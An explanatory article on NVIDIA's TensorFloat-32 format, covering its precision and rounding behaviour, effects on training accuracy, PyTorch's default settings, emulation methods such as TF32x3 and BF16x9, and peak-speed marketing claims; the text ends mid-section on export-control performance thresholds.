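# TensorFloat-32 and reduced-precision training on NVIDIA GPUs

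## What TF32 is and how a tensor core uses it

TensorFloat-32 (TF32) is a way of multiplying matrices on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA introduced it in May 2020 with the A100, a data-center GPU. In TF32 mode, the GPU takes ordinary 32-bit numbers, keeps their range, drops 13 bits of their precision, and multiplies them on special matrix hardware. The results are ordinary 32-bit numbers. A program that trains a neural network in 32-bit arithmetic can therefore use the faster hardware without changes to its code, but most of the numbers that go into a multiplication will have a small error.

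### How a computer stores a number

Most numerical software stores real numbers in floating-point form, which is scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign. A group of bits called the exponent gives the power of two that sets the number's scale, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, give the binary digits after the point:

value = ± 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

The digit before the point is 1 for all but the very smallest values, so the hardware does not store it. The mantissa and this hidden digit form the significand, so a format with 10 mantissa bits has an 11-bit significand.

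NVIDIA's launch post for TF32, *TensorFloat-32 in the A100 GPU Accelerates AI Training, HPC up to 20x* (Kharya), compares number formats to rulers. The exponent bits determine how large an object the ruler can measure, and the mantissa bits determine how fine its lines are. Unlike a real ruler's lines, these get farther apart as the numbers grow. With 10 mantissa bits, there are 1,024 steps between 1 and 2 and the same number between 65,536 and 131,072, where neighboring values are 64 apart. It therefore makes sense to measure rounding error as a fraction of the number. The largest such fraction that rounding to the nearest value can produce is called the unit roundoff, which is 2^−p for a significand of p bits.

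The standard 32-bit format, FP32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, which amounts to about seven decimal digits.

### Matrix multiplication and the tensor core

A typical neural network layer computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs. If each row of a matrix X holds the inputs for one training example in a batch, and a matrix W holds the layer's weights, the layer computes Y = XW. Training then works backward through the layers to find how the network's error changes with each weight. This takes two more matrix products per layer, one with the transpose of W to pass the error signal to the layer below, and one with the transpose of X to compute the gradients of the weights.

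Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications and as many additions. The other steps in a layer mostly process each entry only a few times, and processing each entry of the result once takes about 17 million operations. Matrix multiplication and convolution, which is common in image networks, both use dot products, as NVIDIA explained in *Accelerating AI Training with NVIDIA TF32 Tensor Cores* (2021). A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products.

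NVIDIA's hardware unit for this arithmetic, the tensor core, first shipped in the V100 GPU in 2017. A tensor core computes D = AB + C for small matrices, and software cuts large matrices into tiles that fit. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) describes the tensor core as performing 64 multiply-and-add operations, arranged as 16 dot products of length four, which is what multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices requires.

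*Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) notes that the V100's tensor cores accept only FP16, a 16-bit format. The next generation added integer inputs, according to *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, NVIDIA's manual for the low-level instruction set to which GPU programs compile. Integers are mainly useful for running networks after training. Before the A100, people who trained in FP32 therefore gained nothing from the tensor cores unless they moved their matrix multiplications to FP16, whose narrow range requires extra precautions. NVIDIA's overview of the A100's architecture lists TF32 instructions for FP32 data among the additions, along with BF16, a second 16-bit format, and 64-bit arithmetic for scientific work.

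### The bit layout

TF32 has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, 19 in all. Its exponent is the same length as FP32's, and its mantissa is the same length as FP16's. BF16 also has an 8-bit exponent, but only 7 mantissa bits.

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Total bits | Largest value | Unit roundoff | 70,000, rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 32 | about 3.403 × 10^38 | 2^−24 (0.00000006) | 70,000 |
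| TF32 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 19 | about 3.401 × 10^38 | 2^−11 (0.0005) | 70,016 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 16 | about 3.389 × 10^38 | 2^−8 (0.004) | 70,144 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 65,504 | 2^−11 (0.0005) | overflow |

The last column shows 70,000 in all four formats. In binary, it is 1.000100010111 × 2^16. FP32 stores 23 digits after the point, so it holds the number exactly. TF32 keeps only the first ten, 0001000101, and discards the remaining 11. *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores* (2022) gives the rule for rounding to nearest, which is to round up if the first discarded digit is 1 and any later one is also 1. Both discarded digits are 1 here, so the mantissa becomes 0001000110 and the number becomes 70,016. The TF32 value just below 70,000 is 69,952, which is three times as far away.

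BF16 values near 70,000 are 512 apart, and the nearest one is 70,144. FP16 has as many mantissa bits as TF32, but it cannot represent a number this large because its maximum exponent is 15 and 70,000 needs 16.

NVIDIA's case for TF32 in 2020 rested mainly on this combination of FP32's range and FP16's precision. Kharya argued that experience with FP16 had shown that a 10-bit mantissa leaves "more than sufficient margin" for AI workloads, and that the 8-bit exponent preserves FP32's range. NVIDIA also trained a broad set of vision, language and recommendation networks in TF32 and reported that all of them converged to the same accuracy as in FP32. This evidence came from the vendor, but the argument from FP16 carries over fairly well, because mixed-precision training in FP16 also does its matrix multiplications in the short format and keeps sensitive steps in FP32. The argument is weaker for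 the linear solvers used in scientific computing, for which Kharya also recommended TF32. NVIDIA kept FP32 as the default in cuBLAS, its linear algebra library, because scientific applications need more precision.

TF32's short significand also saves chip area. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the significand's length, so an 11-bit multiplier takes about a fifth of the area of a 24-bit one. FP16 already required 11-bit multipliers.

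### One operation, step by step

The "32" in the name refers to the inputs and outputs. Software passes FP32 numbers in and gets FP32 numbers back, and the 19-bit form exists only on the way into the multiplier. Khattak and Mikaitis call the format "tf19" for this reason or a similar one; the name is certainly the more literal of the two. To compute one entry of a matrix product, the GPU goes through these steps:

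1. It reads a row of the first matrix and a column of the second from memory, as FP32 numbers.
2. It reduces each number to TF32. The mantissa shrinks from 23 bits to 10, and the result still occupies a 32-bit register.
3. The tensor core multiplies the numbers in pairs. Two 11-bit significands give a product of at most 22 bits, and an FP32 significand has 24, so the multiplication itself loses no precision.
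4. The tensor core adds the products to a running sum in the accumulator, which has at least the precision of FP32.
5. It writes the sum out as an FP32 number.

Nearly all of the precision loss therefore happens in step 2. The addition in step 4 is slightly less exact than "FP32 accumulator" suggests. In the PTX manual, NVIDIA promises "at least single precision" for the sums but leaves the order of the additions and their rounding unspecified. Khattak and Mikaitis worked out what the hardware does by testing tensor cores with inputs that reveal single-bit differences. They built a software model of each unit from the outputs, then refined the models against large sets of random inputs until the results matched.

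Researchers found that the A100 adds four TF32 products to the running sum at a time, and that the later H100 and B200 add eight. Before adding, the tensor core lines up the terms with the largest one and cuts off any bits that fall too far to the right. It also truncates the final sum, whereas standard FP32 arithmetic rounds to nearest by default.

For example, suppose the running sum is 1 and the next four products are each 2^−25. The exact answer, 1 + 2^−23, is a valid FP32 number. In Khattak and Mikaitis's model, the A100 keeps 24 binary places after the point, so it discards all four products and returns 1. The H100 keeps 25 and returns the exact answer. The A100's error is about 4,000 times smaller than the unit roundoff of TF32, but truncation always errs toward zero, so these errors add up over a long sum of positive terms.

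TF32 saves no memory because storage stays in FP32. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 67 megabytes with or without TF32, and half as much in FP16 or BF16. The traffic between memory and processor also stays the same, so operations limited by that traffic gain very little. In *Training Neural Networks with Tensor Cores*, a set of NVIDIA training slides, Stosic says that TF32 benefits only operations whose bottleneck is arithmetic.

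Much of the training program also runs without TF32. NVIDIA says TF32 accelerates linear layers, convolutions, recurrent cells and attention blocks. Normalization layers, which rescale a layer's values to a standard spread, still run in FP32, and so does the optimizer, which updates the weights after each training step.

The optimizer's precision matters because single updates are often tiny. If a weight is 1 and each update adds 0.0001, the multiplication after the first update still uses 1, because the next TF32 value is about 1.001. But the stored FP32 weight keeps the change. After five updates it is 1.0005, which is just past the midpoint, so the multiplication uses the weight rounded up to about 1.001. If the program stored its weights with only 10 mantissa bits, each update would be rounded away and the weight would stay at 1.

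### Rounding or truncation

Published descriptions of step 2 conflict. NVIDIA states that the operation rounds FP32 inputs to TF32. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training networks, says in *Numerical accuracy* (2026) that "only the first 10 bits of the input mantissa are read". If nothing else happened to the inputs, this would truncate them, so 70,000 would become 69,952 and the largest possible relative error would double, from 2^−11 to 2^−10.

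The PTX manual resolves most of the conflict because it assigns the two events to separate instructions. The conversion instruction, `cvt`, turns an FP32 number into a TF32 number, and the programmer must name a rounding mode. On the A100, the only mode available for this conversion is rounding to nearest, with ties going away from zero. From the H100 onward, programmers can also choose truncation, or rounding to nearest with ties going to the even neighbor. The two round-to-nearest modes differ only for numbers exactly halfway between two TF32 values. For instance, 70,048 becomes 70,080 under the A100's rule and 70,016 when ties go to the even neighbor.

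The multiplication instruction, `mma`, comes afterward and expects inputs that are already in TF32. Its specification contains no rounding step and no rule for a register that still holds all 23 mantissa bits of an FP32 number. NVIDIA guarantees at least 10 bits of precision for TF32 and leaves the internal layout to each implementation.

Both descriptions can be correct. The conversion rounds the number before the tensor core receives it, so when the tensor core reads ten mantissa bits, the other thirteen no longer hold useful information. This rounds 70,000 to 70,016. According to NVIDIA, matrix multiplications and convolutions convert their inputs right before multiplying, so users of its libraries should expect rounding. If custom GPU code skips the conversion and passes raw FP32 numbers to `mma`, no rounding takes place, and hardware that reads only ten bits would use 69,952.

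PyTorch's page also contrasts AMD's MI300, a competing GPU that rounds down when it adds up products, with NVIDIA's TF32, which "rounds to nearest". That phrase matches NVIDIA's description of the input conversion, but if it refers to the addition, it conflicts with the measurements of Khattak and Mikaitis, who found truncation in the TF32 sums of every NVIDIA GPU they list.

The reduced precision of the inputs is the easier effect for users to notice. PyTorch warns that multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should return it unchanged, may give a different result in TF32. For example, an entry of 70,000 becomes 70,016.

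## What the lost precision costs

Changing 70,000 to 70,016 is an error of about 0.02%. Whether that matters depends on what the multiplication is for. An engineer solving a system of equations needs each matrix product to be right, while someone training a neural network needs the finished network to perform well, which it may do even if every product was slightly off. People use "accuracy" to mean both the correctness of the products and the performance of the network, which explains some of the disagreement about TF32.

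### The error of one matrix product

TF32's unit roundoff, 2^−11, is 8,192 times FP32's 2^−24, but the measured gap between TF32 and FP32 products is much narrower.

*CUDA semantics*, in the PyTorch 1.7.1 documentation, includes a test that multiplies two 10,240 × 10,240 matrices of random numbers in TF32 and FP32 and compares the results with a 64-bit reference. The largest error in any entry was 0.1747 in TF32 and 0.0031 in FP32. Divided by the average size of an entry, about 81, these errors are 0.0022 and 0.000039. TF32's error was about 56 times as large as FP32's, although the spacing between TF32 values is 8,192 times as wide.

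The difference comes from the additions. Each entry is a sum of 10,240 products, and the running sum is often near 100, where neighboring FP32 values are about 0.000008 apart. Rounding after each addition can introduce an error of up to half that gap. Rounding the inputs alone would put FP32's worst entry off by about 0.1747 / 8,192, or 0.00002. The measured error is about 145 times larger, so nearly all of it comes from summing. TF32 has summation errors too, but they are small compared with the errors from rounding its inputs.

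The same test suggests that the GPU shortens its inputs by rounding to nearest, although PyTorch described this step as truncation in 1.7.1. For random numbers like these, rounding to nearest should give a typical error of about 0.03 per entry and a largest error of about 0.17 among 105 million entries. Truncation should give a largest error of about 0.45. The largest measured error was 0.1747.

Random matrices are a fairly kind test, because TF32 does most harm when large terms cancel. Take the row (1.0001, 1) and the column (1, −1). Their product is 0.0001, but TF32 rounds 1.0001 to 1 and returns 0. Bayraktar, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM*, give a bound for the relative error of a dot product of two lists x and y with k terms each:

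relative error ≤ k · u · κ, where κ = ‖x‖ ‖y‖ / |x · y|

Here u is the unit roundoff and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x. The condition number κ is 1 when the two vectors are parallel and grows without limit as they approach a right angle. FP32 errors are usually 16 to 32 times smaller than the bound above. In TF32, rounding the inputs adds a term of up to about 2 · 2^−11 · κ, so the error can be as large as the answer once κ reaches about 1,000. In the example above, κ is about 20,000.

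Errors also build up when each product is an input to the next, as in the layers of a network. In a test on tensor cores of the A100's generation, researchers multiplied a chain of small random matrices. The error grew with the length of the chain in every format, fastest in BF16. TF32 and FP16 had the same error until the tenth multiplication, when FP16 overflowed. Each dot product has eight terms, so each multiplication makes the entries about √8 times larger. After ten multiplications, a typical entry is near 33,000, and some exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504.

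The accumulator's rounding has a smaller effect, but it matters for recovering full precision. In *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores*, Ootomo and Yokota examined an existing method that corrects the input error of FP16 products but is still less accurate than FP32. When they simulated the tensor core in software, rounding the running sum to nearest made the method as accurate as FP32, while truncating the sum reproduced the shortfall, which grew with matrix size.

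Truncation rounds toward zero, so its errors largely cancel across a matrix with mixed signs. AMD's MI300 rounds down, which makes every sum slightly too low. According to PyTorch, the resulting error grows with the square root of the number of terms and reaches a few thousandths for typical random inputs, two to three times the error on NVIDIA hardware. Graziani (2026) tested three AMD architectures in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* and found that rounding and accumulator width also vary between generations from the same vendor. No software setting can make devices that differ in these ways return identical results.

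### The quality of the trained network

NVIDIA's main evidence that TF32 is good enough for training is a set of tests on more than 80 networks, with tasks ranging from image recognition and translation to logical reasoning. Stosic reports that NVIDIA ran the training scripts unmodified, with the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) in TF32 and FP32.

Two training runs of the same network rarely end with the same accuracy, even in the same format, because they start from different random weights and the GPU may add numbers in a different order. To measure this variation, NVIDIA trained DenseNet-201, an image classifier, with 60 random seeds:

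| Format | Mean accuracy (%) | Median | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 77.53 | 77.57 | 77.29 | 77.67 | 0.09 |
| TF32 | 77.54 | 77.55 | 77.29 | 77.79 | 0.09 |

If each format had 60 runs, the uncertainty in the difference between the means is about 0.03 percentage points, so a real loss of even 0.1 points would have shown up. This is strong evidence that DenseNet-201 did not lose that much.

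For most of the other networks, Stosic gives one result per format. Of the 24 image classifiers listed, TF32 scored higher on 12, lower on 10 and the same on 2, and the largest drop was 0.15 points. These differences are about what chance would produce if the formats were equally good.

The least favorable result for TF32 comes from the language model BERT on SQuAD v2, a question-answering test that includes questions with no answer. BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.68 in FP32 and 75.67 in TF32. On the earlier SQuAD v1, the TF32 score was only 0.29 lower, and the pre-training loss was the same in both formats. Stosic attributes all such differences to run-to-run variation. That may well be right, but a full point is a large difference to attribute to variation without repeated runs of BERT, and the slides show the spread between runs only for DenseNet-201.

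The tests make it unlikely that TF32 generally harms ordinary training. They cannot rule out problems in unusual networks, because NVIDIA chose the networks and most were well-known designs. The scores are also a crude measure of numerical error. An image classifier is scored as correct if it ranks the right label first, however inexact its outputs are, but a network that predicts forces between atoms has to calculate those forces accurately.

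### The dispute over defaults

NVIDIA's neural network library, cuDNN, used TF32 by default for convolutions from version 8.0, while its linear algebra library, cuBLAS, kept FP32 as the default in version 11.0. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow call both libraries and can choose the mode themselves. NVIDIA also distributes software containers that bundle a framework with its libraries. It turned TF32 on in the PyTorch, TensorFlow and MXNet containers from release 20.06 (June 2020), which included TensorFlow 1.15. The containers kept FP32 for solvers, and users could switch TF32 off everywhere by setting the environment variable `NVIDIA_TF32_OVERRIDE=0`.

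PyTorch 1.7 also turned TF32 on by default for matrix multiplications and convolutions, and users with new GPUs began to report what looked like bugs. *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a proposal on the PyTorch developers' forum, collects many of the reports. In the simplest, multiplying a 1 × 1 matrix containing 1.0 by one containing 1.0001 gave 1. This is the correct TF32 answer, but a user who had asked for 32-bit arithmetic had no reason to expect it.

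Other users found that their results changed when they moved a program from an older GPU to an RTX 3090. One user's geometric data changed under a rotation that should have had no effect on it. Some models of physical systems have to respect conservation laws, and some chemistry models must give the same answer when a molecule is rotated. Both rely on constant matrices with exact mathematical meanings, which TF32 degraded. A developer who often worked with ill-conditioned matrices wrote that TF32 "pretty much always breaks" this work. NVIDIA's own reference code for StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator, switched TF32 off for matrix multiplication.

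Supporters of the default, including one of the users who complained, argued that most programs ran much faster with little or no loss, and that many users would never find the setting on their own. But the same code gave different answers on different GPUs, and users had no indication why. PyTorch's developers also had a precedent for making users opt in. Automatic mixed precision, a popular feature that moves suitable operations to 16 bits, is off until users turn it on, so they know where to look when something goes wrong.

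PyTorch's developers considered enabling TF32 only for operations that could tolerate it. They rejected this because the setting was a global switch, and changing it for each operation would have slowed programs and made their behavior harder to understand. After consulting NVIDIA, they turned TF32 off for matrix multiplication in PyTorch 1.12. They kept it on for convolutions, which had caused very few of the reported problems.

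The change put the burden on users who wanted speed, which seems right. Users can tell when a program is slow and look for a remedy, but they may not notice slightly wrong numbers, or may spend days looking for a bug in the wrong place.

PyTorch 2.14 has the same defaults, with TF32 off for matrix multiplication and on for convolutions. The developers still recommend turning TF32 on for matrix multiplication in networks that do not need full precision, by setting `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.fp32_precision` to `"tf32"`. This setting replaces the older `allow_tf32` switch, which they plan to retire. Users who need full precision everywhere must set `torch.backends.cudnn.conv.fp32_precision` to `"ieee"`.

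### A failure in molecular dynamics

In October 2026, researchers at NVIDIA and EPFL, a Swiss technical university, published a test of a kind of program for which NVIDIA's 2020 evidence was inconclusive. They used the Point Edge Transformer, a network that predicts the energy of atoms from their positions. The slope of the energy with respect to an atom's position gives the force on that atom. A molecular dynamics simulation uses the forces to move all the atoms a tiny step, computes new forces, and repeats this many times, so small errors can accumulate.

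Park (2026), in *NVIDIA, 재학습 없이 MLIP 분자 동역학을 최대 1.7배 가속한 Tensor Core FP32*, a Korean-language summary of the work, reports that the energy of the simulated system drifted with plain TF32. Structure relaxation, which moves atoms until they settle into a low-energy arrangement, also failed to converge. Relaxation normally stops when the forces fall below a small threshold, and rounding errors probably kept the computed forces above it.

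The network's weights were the same in every format, so the problem came from the arithmetic used to run the network. The researchers fixed the problem without retraining the network or giving up the tensor cores.

### Getting the precision back

The repair, called TF32x3, stores each FP32 number as two TF32 numbers. The first is the number rounded to TF32, and the second is the remainder, also rounded to TF32:

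a ≈ a_hi + a_lo and b ≈ b_hi + b_lo

Multiplying the two sums gives four products:

a · b ≈ a_hi · b_hi + a_hi · b_lo + a_lo · b_hi + a_lo · b_lo

Each remainder is at most 2^−11 of its number, so the product of the two remainders is at most about 2^−22 of the full product. Ootomo and Yokota note that such a small term hardly affects an FP32 result, which has 23 mantissa bits. TF32x3 therefore drops it and computes the other three products.

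For example, 70,000 splits into 70,016 and −16. The exact square of 70,000 is 4,900,000,000. Plain TF32 computes 70,016² = 4,902,240,256, which is about 0.05% too high. Adding the two cross products, each 70,016 × −16, gives 4,899,999,744. The dropped product, (−16)², accounts for the missing 256. FP32 values are 512 apart at this size, and ordinary FP32 multiplication also returns 4,899,999,744.

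Ootomo and Yokota calculated that a pair of 11-bit significands keeps an average of 23.75 of FP32's 24 bits. The average exceeds 22 because the remainder has its own sign and often begins or ends with zeros. Ootomo and Yokota also moved the main summation from the tensor core to the GPU's ordinary FP32 units, which round to nearest. With that change, their TF32 version matched FP32's accuracy across the whole range of exponents they tested, and on the A100 it still ran faster than FP32's theoretical peak.

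In the molecular dynamics tests, TF32x3 behaved much like FP32 and ran each simulation step up to 1.5 times faster on an A100. TF32x3 replaces each FP32 product with three TF32 products, and TF32 has eight times the peak speed of FP32 on that GPU, so the multiplications alone could run at most about 2.7 times faster. Park notes that the researchers used an older implementation from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library for matrix multiplication, rather than Ootomo and Yokota's.

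For newer GPUs, NVIDIA developed BF16x9, which splits each number into three BF16 values:

a = a₀ + 2^−8 · a₁ + 2^−16 · a₂

Three BF16 numbers, with 8 significand bits each, cover the 24-bit significand of an FP32 number, and BF16 has the same exponent range as FP32. Multiplying two FP32 numbers split this way takes nine products. The GPU groups the products by size into five bands and adds the smallest band first, so that small contributions are less likely to be rounded away in a large running sum. Leaving out the three smallest products would barely change the typical error, but Bayraktar and colleagues kept all nine because this slightly lowers the worst-case error and lets the method handle the smallest FP32 numbers.

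| Method | Pieces per number | Products | Significand bits kept | Top speed of a molecular dynamics step, relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 1 | 1 | 11 | faster than TF32x3, but energy drifts |
| TF32x3 | 2 | 3 | 23.75 on average | 1.5 times (A100) |
| BF16x9 | 3 | 9 | 24 | 1.7 times (B300) |

BF16x9 requires nine products, but on the GB200, a recent data-center system, the peak speed of BF16 is 28 times that of FP32. Bayraktar and colleagues measured matrix multiplications up to three times faster with BF16x9 than in FP32. They also compared the two methods on 10,000 pairs of matrices at each of several condition numbers. BF16x9 had the lower average error and was more accurate in most cases. All of these researchers work for NVIDIA, but they published the method, and others can check it in cuBLAS.

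Weather forecasting software repeatedly converts data between points on a map and a sum of waves. The researchers ran 1,000 conversions in each direction on real data at a resolution of 25 kilometers. BF16x9 was as accurate as FP32, but TF32x3 was less accurate for wind velocities. In plain TF32, the error grows exponentially with the number of repetitions, whereas in FP32 it usually grows linearly. TF32x3 is therefore a large improvement on TF32, but it can't always fully replace FP32.

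BF16x9 depends on hardware in NVIDIA's Blackwell data-center GPUs that rescales the running sum between bands. Bayraktar and colleagues estimate that without this hardware, the tensor cores could be idle up to 40% of the time. Users have to request the method, either through an environment variable in cuBLAS or, from PyTorch 2.15, by setting the same `fp32_precision` option to `"bfx9"`.

Splitting numbers into still more pieces can emulate 64-bit arithmetic, but the benefit is more disputed. AMD argues that the leading approach, the Ozaki scheme, suits less than 10% of scientific computing workloads and triples memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). At the time, AMD was promoting the MI430X, a rival accelerator with 64-bit hardware.

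## How TF32 changed the speed figures quoted for GPUs

In the best-known claim about TF32, Kharya wrote at the launch in 2020 that TF32 on the A100 could be up to 10 times faster than FP32 on the V100, the previous generation, and up to 20 times faster with structured sparsity, a feature that skips zeros. Most of the tenfold gain comes from TF32's eightfold speed advantage over FP32 on the A100, which also lets TF32x3 beat FP32 there. In plain FP32, the A100 is only 1.24 times as fast as the V100.

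### What a peak figure measures

GPU makers quote speeds in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion FLOP/s. Peak FLOP/s is the hardware's theoretical maximum, assuming every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle. By convention, a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations.

The A100's peak speed is the number of operations it can complete per cycle multiplied by its clock speed. In an overview of the chip's architecture, NVIDIA (2020) lists 108 processor blocks with four tensor cores each, and each tensor core completes 256 FP16 multiply-and-add steps per cycle. Counting each step as two operations, the chip completes 221,184 operations per cycle. At its boost clock of about 1.41 billion cycles per second, the peak is 312 TFLOP/s. TF32 runs at half that rate, or 156 TFLOP/s. The 6,912 ordinary FP32 units each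 complete one multiply-and-add per cycle, for a peak of 19.5 TFLOP/s.

### Where the 20 comes from

NVIDIA lists the V100 at 15.7 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 125 TFLOP/s in FP16 on its tensor cores. The A100's datasheet, from NVIDIA (2021), gives 156 TFLOP/s for TF32 and 312 with sparsity. Dividing these by 15.7 gives 9.9 and 19.9, so the arithmetic behind the claim is correct. The larger ratio is the product of three factors:

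19.9 ≈ 1.24 (faster FP32 units) × 8 (from FP32 units to TF32 tensor cores) × 2 (sparsity)

Only the factor of 1.24 compares the same arithmetic on both chips. The factor of 8 comes partly from TF32's shorter mantissa and partly from the tensor cores' design. The A100's 64-bit figures allow a rough estimate of each contribution. Its tensor cores keep full precision in that format and still double the speed of the ordinary units, from 9.7 to 19.5 TFLOP/s. If tensor cores would also have doubled the speed of full FP32, the shorter mantissa accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

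The last factor is the hardest to defend for training. Structured sparsity requires at least two of every four neighboring weights in a row to be zero. Software stores the other two weights with their positions, which nearly halves the memory the matrix needs. The tensor core uses the positions to pick out the matching entries of the other matrix and skips the remaining multiplications. NVIDIA counts the skipped operations in its figure of 312 "effective" TFLOP/s for TF32, although the hardware never performs that many operations in a second.

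A network in training rarely has weights like these. NVIDIA recommended training with ordinary weights first, setting half of them to zero, and then training a little more to recover the lost accuracy. Most of the training is over by then, so sparsity mainly speeds up inference (running the finished network). NVIDIA described faster training with sparsity as an active research area, and Stosic lists sparsity as an inference feature. A year later, NVIDIA wrote in the datasheet that sparsity "can also improve the performance of model training", but gave no measurement.

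Even a network whose weights had suitable zeros from the start would not get the full factor of two. Only two of the three matrix products per layer involve the weights, so the zeros do not speed up the third. If the three products take equally long, the overall speedup from sparsity is 1.5 times, which reduces the 20-fold figure to 15-fold.

The 10x claim also used a baseline that applied only to people who had not switched to mixed precision. For programs that already used the V100's tensor cores in FP16, the A100's dense peak was only 2.5 times as high in FP16 (312 teraFLOPS against 125) and 1.25 times as high in TF32. Stosic reports that switching to mixed precision already made training 2 to 6 times faster on the V100.

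The datasheet's wording is worse, describing 312 TFLOP/s as 20 times Volta's "Tensor floating-point operations per second" for training. The tensor cores in the V100, a Volta GPU, reach 125 TFLOP/s, so the correct ratio is 2.5. The ratio is 20 only if 312 TFLOP/s is compared with the speed of the V100's ordinary FP32 units.

### What programs gained

PyTorch's test with 10,240 × 10,240 matrices, which showed the size of TF32's errors, also gives timings. PyTorch measured 0.016 seconds in TF32 and 0.11 seconds in FP32 on the A100's chip. Multiplying two such matrices takes 2 × 10,240³ operations, or about 2.15 trillion, so the achieved speeds were:

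- TF32: 2.15 trillion / 0.016 s ≈ 134 TFLOP/s, or 86% of the peak
- FP32: 2.15 trillion / 0.11 s ≈ 19.5 TFLOP/s, or about 100% of the peak

The FP32 timing has only two digits, so the true FP32 speed could be a few percent lower. Either way, TF32 was about seven times faster on the same chip, close to the theoretical factor of eight. For large matrices, the dense peak is a realistic guide to actual speed.

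Whole training runs gained less. Programs that NVIDIA moved from FP32 on the V100 to TF32 on the A100 ran 2 to 6 times faster. Stosic reports speedups of about 2 times for convolutional networks, more than 3 for recurrent ones, and 4 to 6 for transformers, the design behind most language models. Kharya's figure for BERT, a transformer, was 6.

Memory bandwidth explains much of the shortfall. TF32 does not reduce memory traffic, and the A100's memory bandwidth of 1,555 gigabytes per second is only 1.73 times the V100's, so a step that spends all its time moving data can run only about 1.7 times faster. Suppose a program spent 86% of its time on the V100 multiplying matrices and the rest moving data. If the A100 ran the first part 10 times faster and the second 1.73 times faster, the whole program would run 6 times faster, as BERT did.

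Small matrix products can also be limited by memory bandwidth. Multiplying two n × n matrices in FP32 takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 12n² bytes, since the GPU has to read two matrices and write one. That allows at most n/6 operations per byte. At its TF32 peak, the A100 performs about 100 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so n has to be at least about 600 to keep the tensor cores busy. In plain FP32, n only has to be about 75. Faster arithmetic therefore leaves more of a program limited by memory bandwidth, and 16-bit formats help because they halve the traffic. NVIDIA measured a further speedup of up to about 2 times from switching from TF32 to FP16.

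The charge that NVIDIA inflated its figures is therefore partly right. People with unmodified FP32 programs got much faster training, and the comparison between TF32 and FP32 was the one that mattered to them, even though the two formats differ in precision. The 10x figure was fair as a peak, although no program in NVIDIA's tests came close to it. The 20x figure was misleading for training because it depended on zeros that an unmodified program has no reason to contain.

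### Peak speeds since the A100

NVIDIA has since added 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, FP8 and FP4, and now uses them for its headline figures. The table gives peak TFLOP/s without sparsity or emulation.

| Format | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | 75 | 75 |
| TF32 | – | 156 | 495 | 1,125 | 1,125 |
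| FP16 | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| FP8 | – | – | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| FP4 | – | – | – | 9,000 | 13,500 |

NVIDIA quotes most tensor-core speeds for the H100 and later GPUs with sparsity, so the table shows half the quoted values. The B200 and B300 speeds are one-eighth of the totals for NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards. The same chips run slightly faster in some other systems.

From the A100 to the B200, the highest dense floating-point figure rose from 312 to 9,000 TFLOP/s, a factor of 29. FP16 and TF32 speeds each rose by a factor of 7.2, and the remaining factor of 4 comes from quoting FP4 instead of FP16. Part of the 7.2-fold increase comes from using more silicon, since a B200 contains two large chips. The B300's FP4 peak is 1.5 times the B200's, but its FP8, FP16 and TF32 peaks are unchanged, and its 64-bit peak is about 1.3 TFLOP/s, down from about 37.

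NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimated at the Hot Chips conference in 2023 that the inference speed of a single NVIDIA GPU had grown about 1,000-fold in ten years. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions such as those of the tensor core, 2.5 to better manufacturing, and 2 to sparsity. Shorter formats were the largest factor, but they account for only about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

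In January 2026, NVIDIA announced 35,000 TFLOP/s for 4-bit training and 50,000 for 4-bit inference on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. It also quoted 400 TFLOP/s for FP32 matrix multiplication using emulation on the tensor cores, compared with 130 TFLOP/s on Rubin's ordinary FP32 units. Comparing emulated FP32 with ordinary FP32 is easier to defend than comparing TF32 with FP32, provided the emulated result has FP32 accuracy. But buyers now have to check whether a peak labeled "FP32" refers to the ordinary units, TF32 or emulation. They also need to know how much of a 4-bit peak real training can use.

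### Export controls and total processing performance

Governments also use peak speeds, and they have to decide how much operations on short numbers should count. US export rules once used a measure called composite theoretical performance, which included these operations. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), this overstated the scientific capability of some computers by up to a factor of two, because cheap processors had become good at short operations. That was one reason the government replaced the measure.

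AI chips made short operations important again. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency introduced a chip threshold based on total processing performance (TPP). The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) has the same formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

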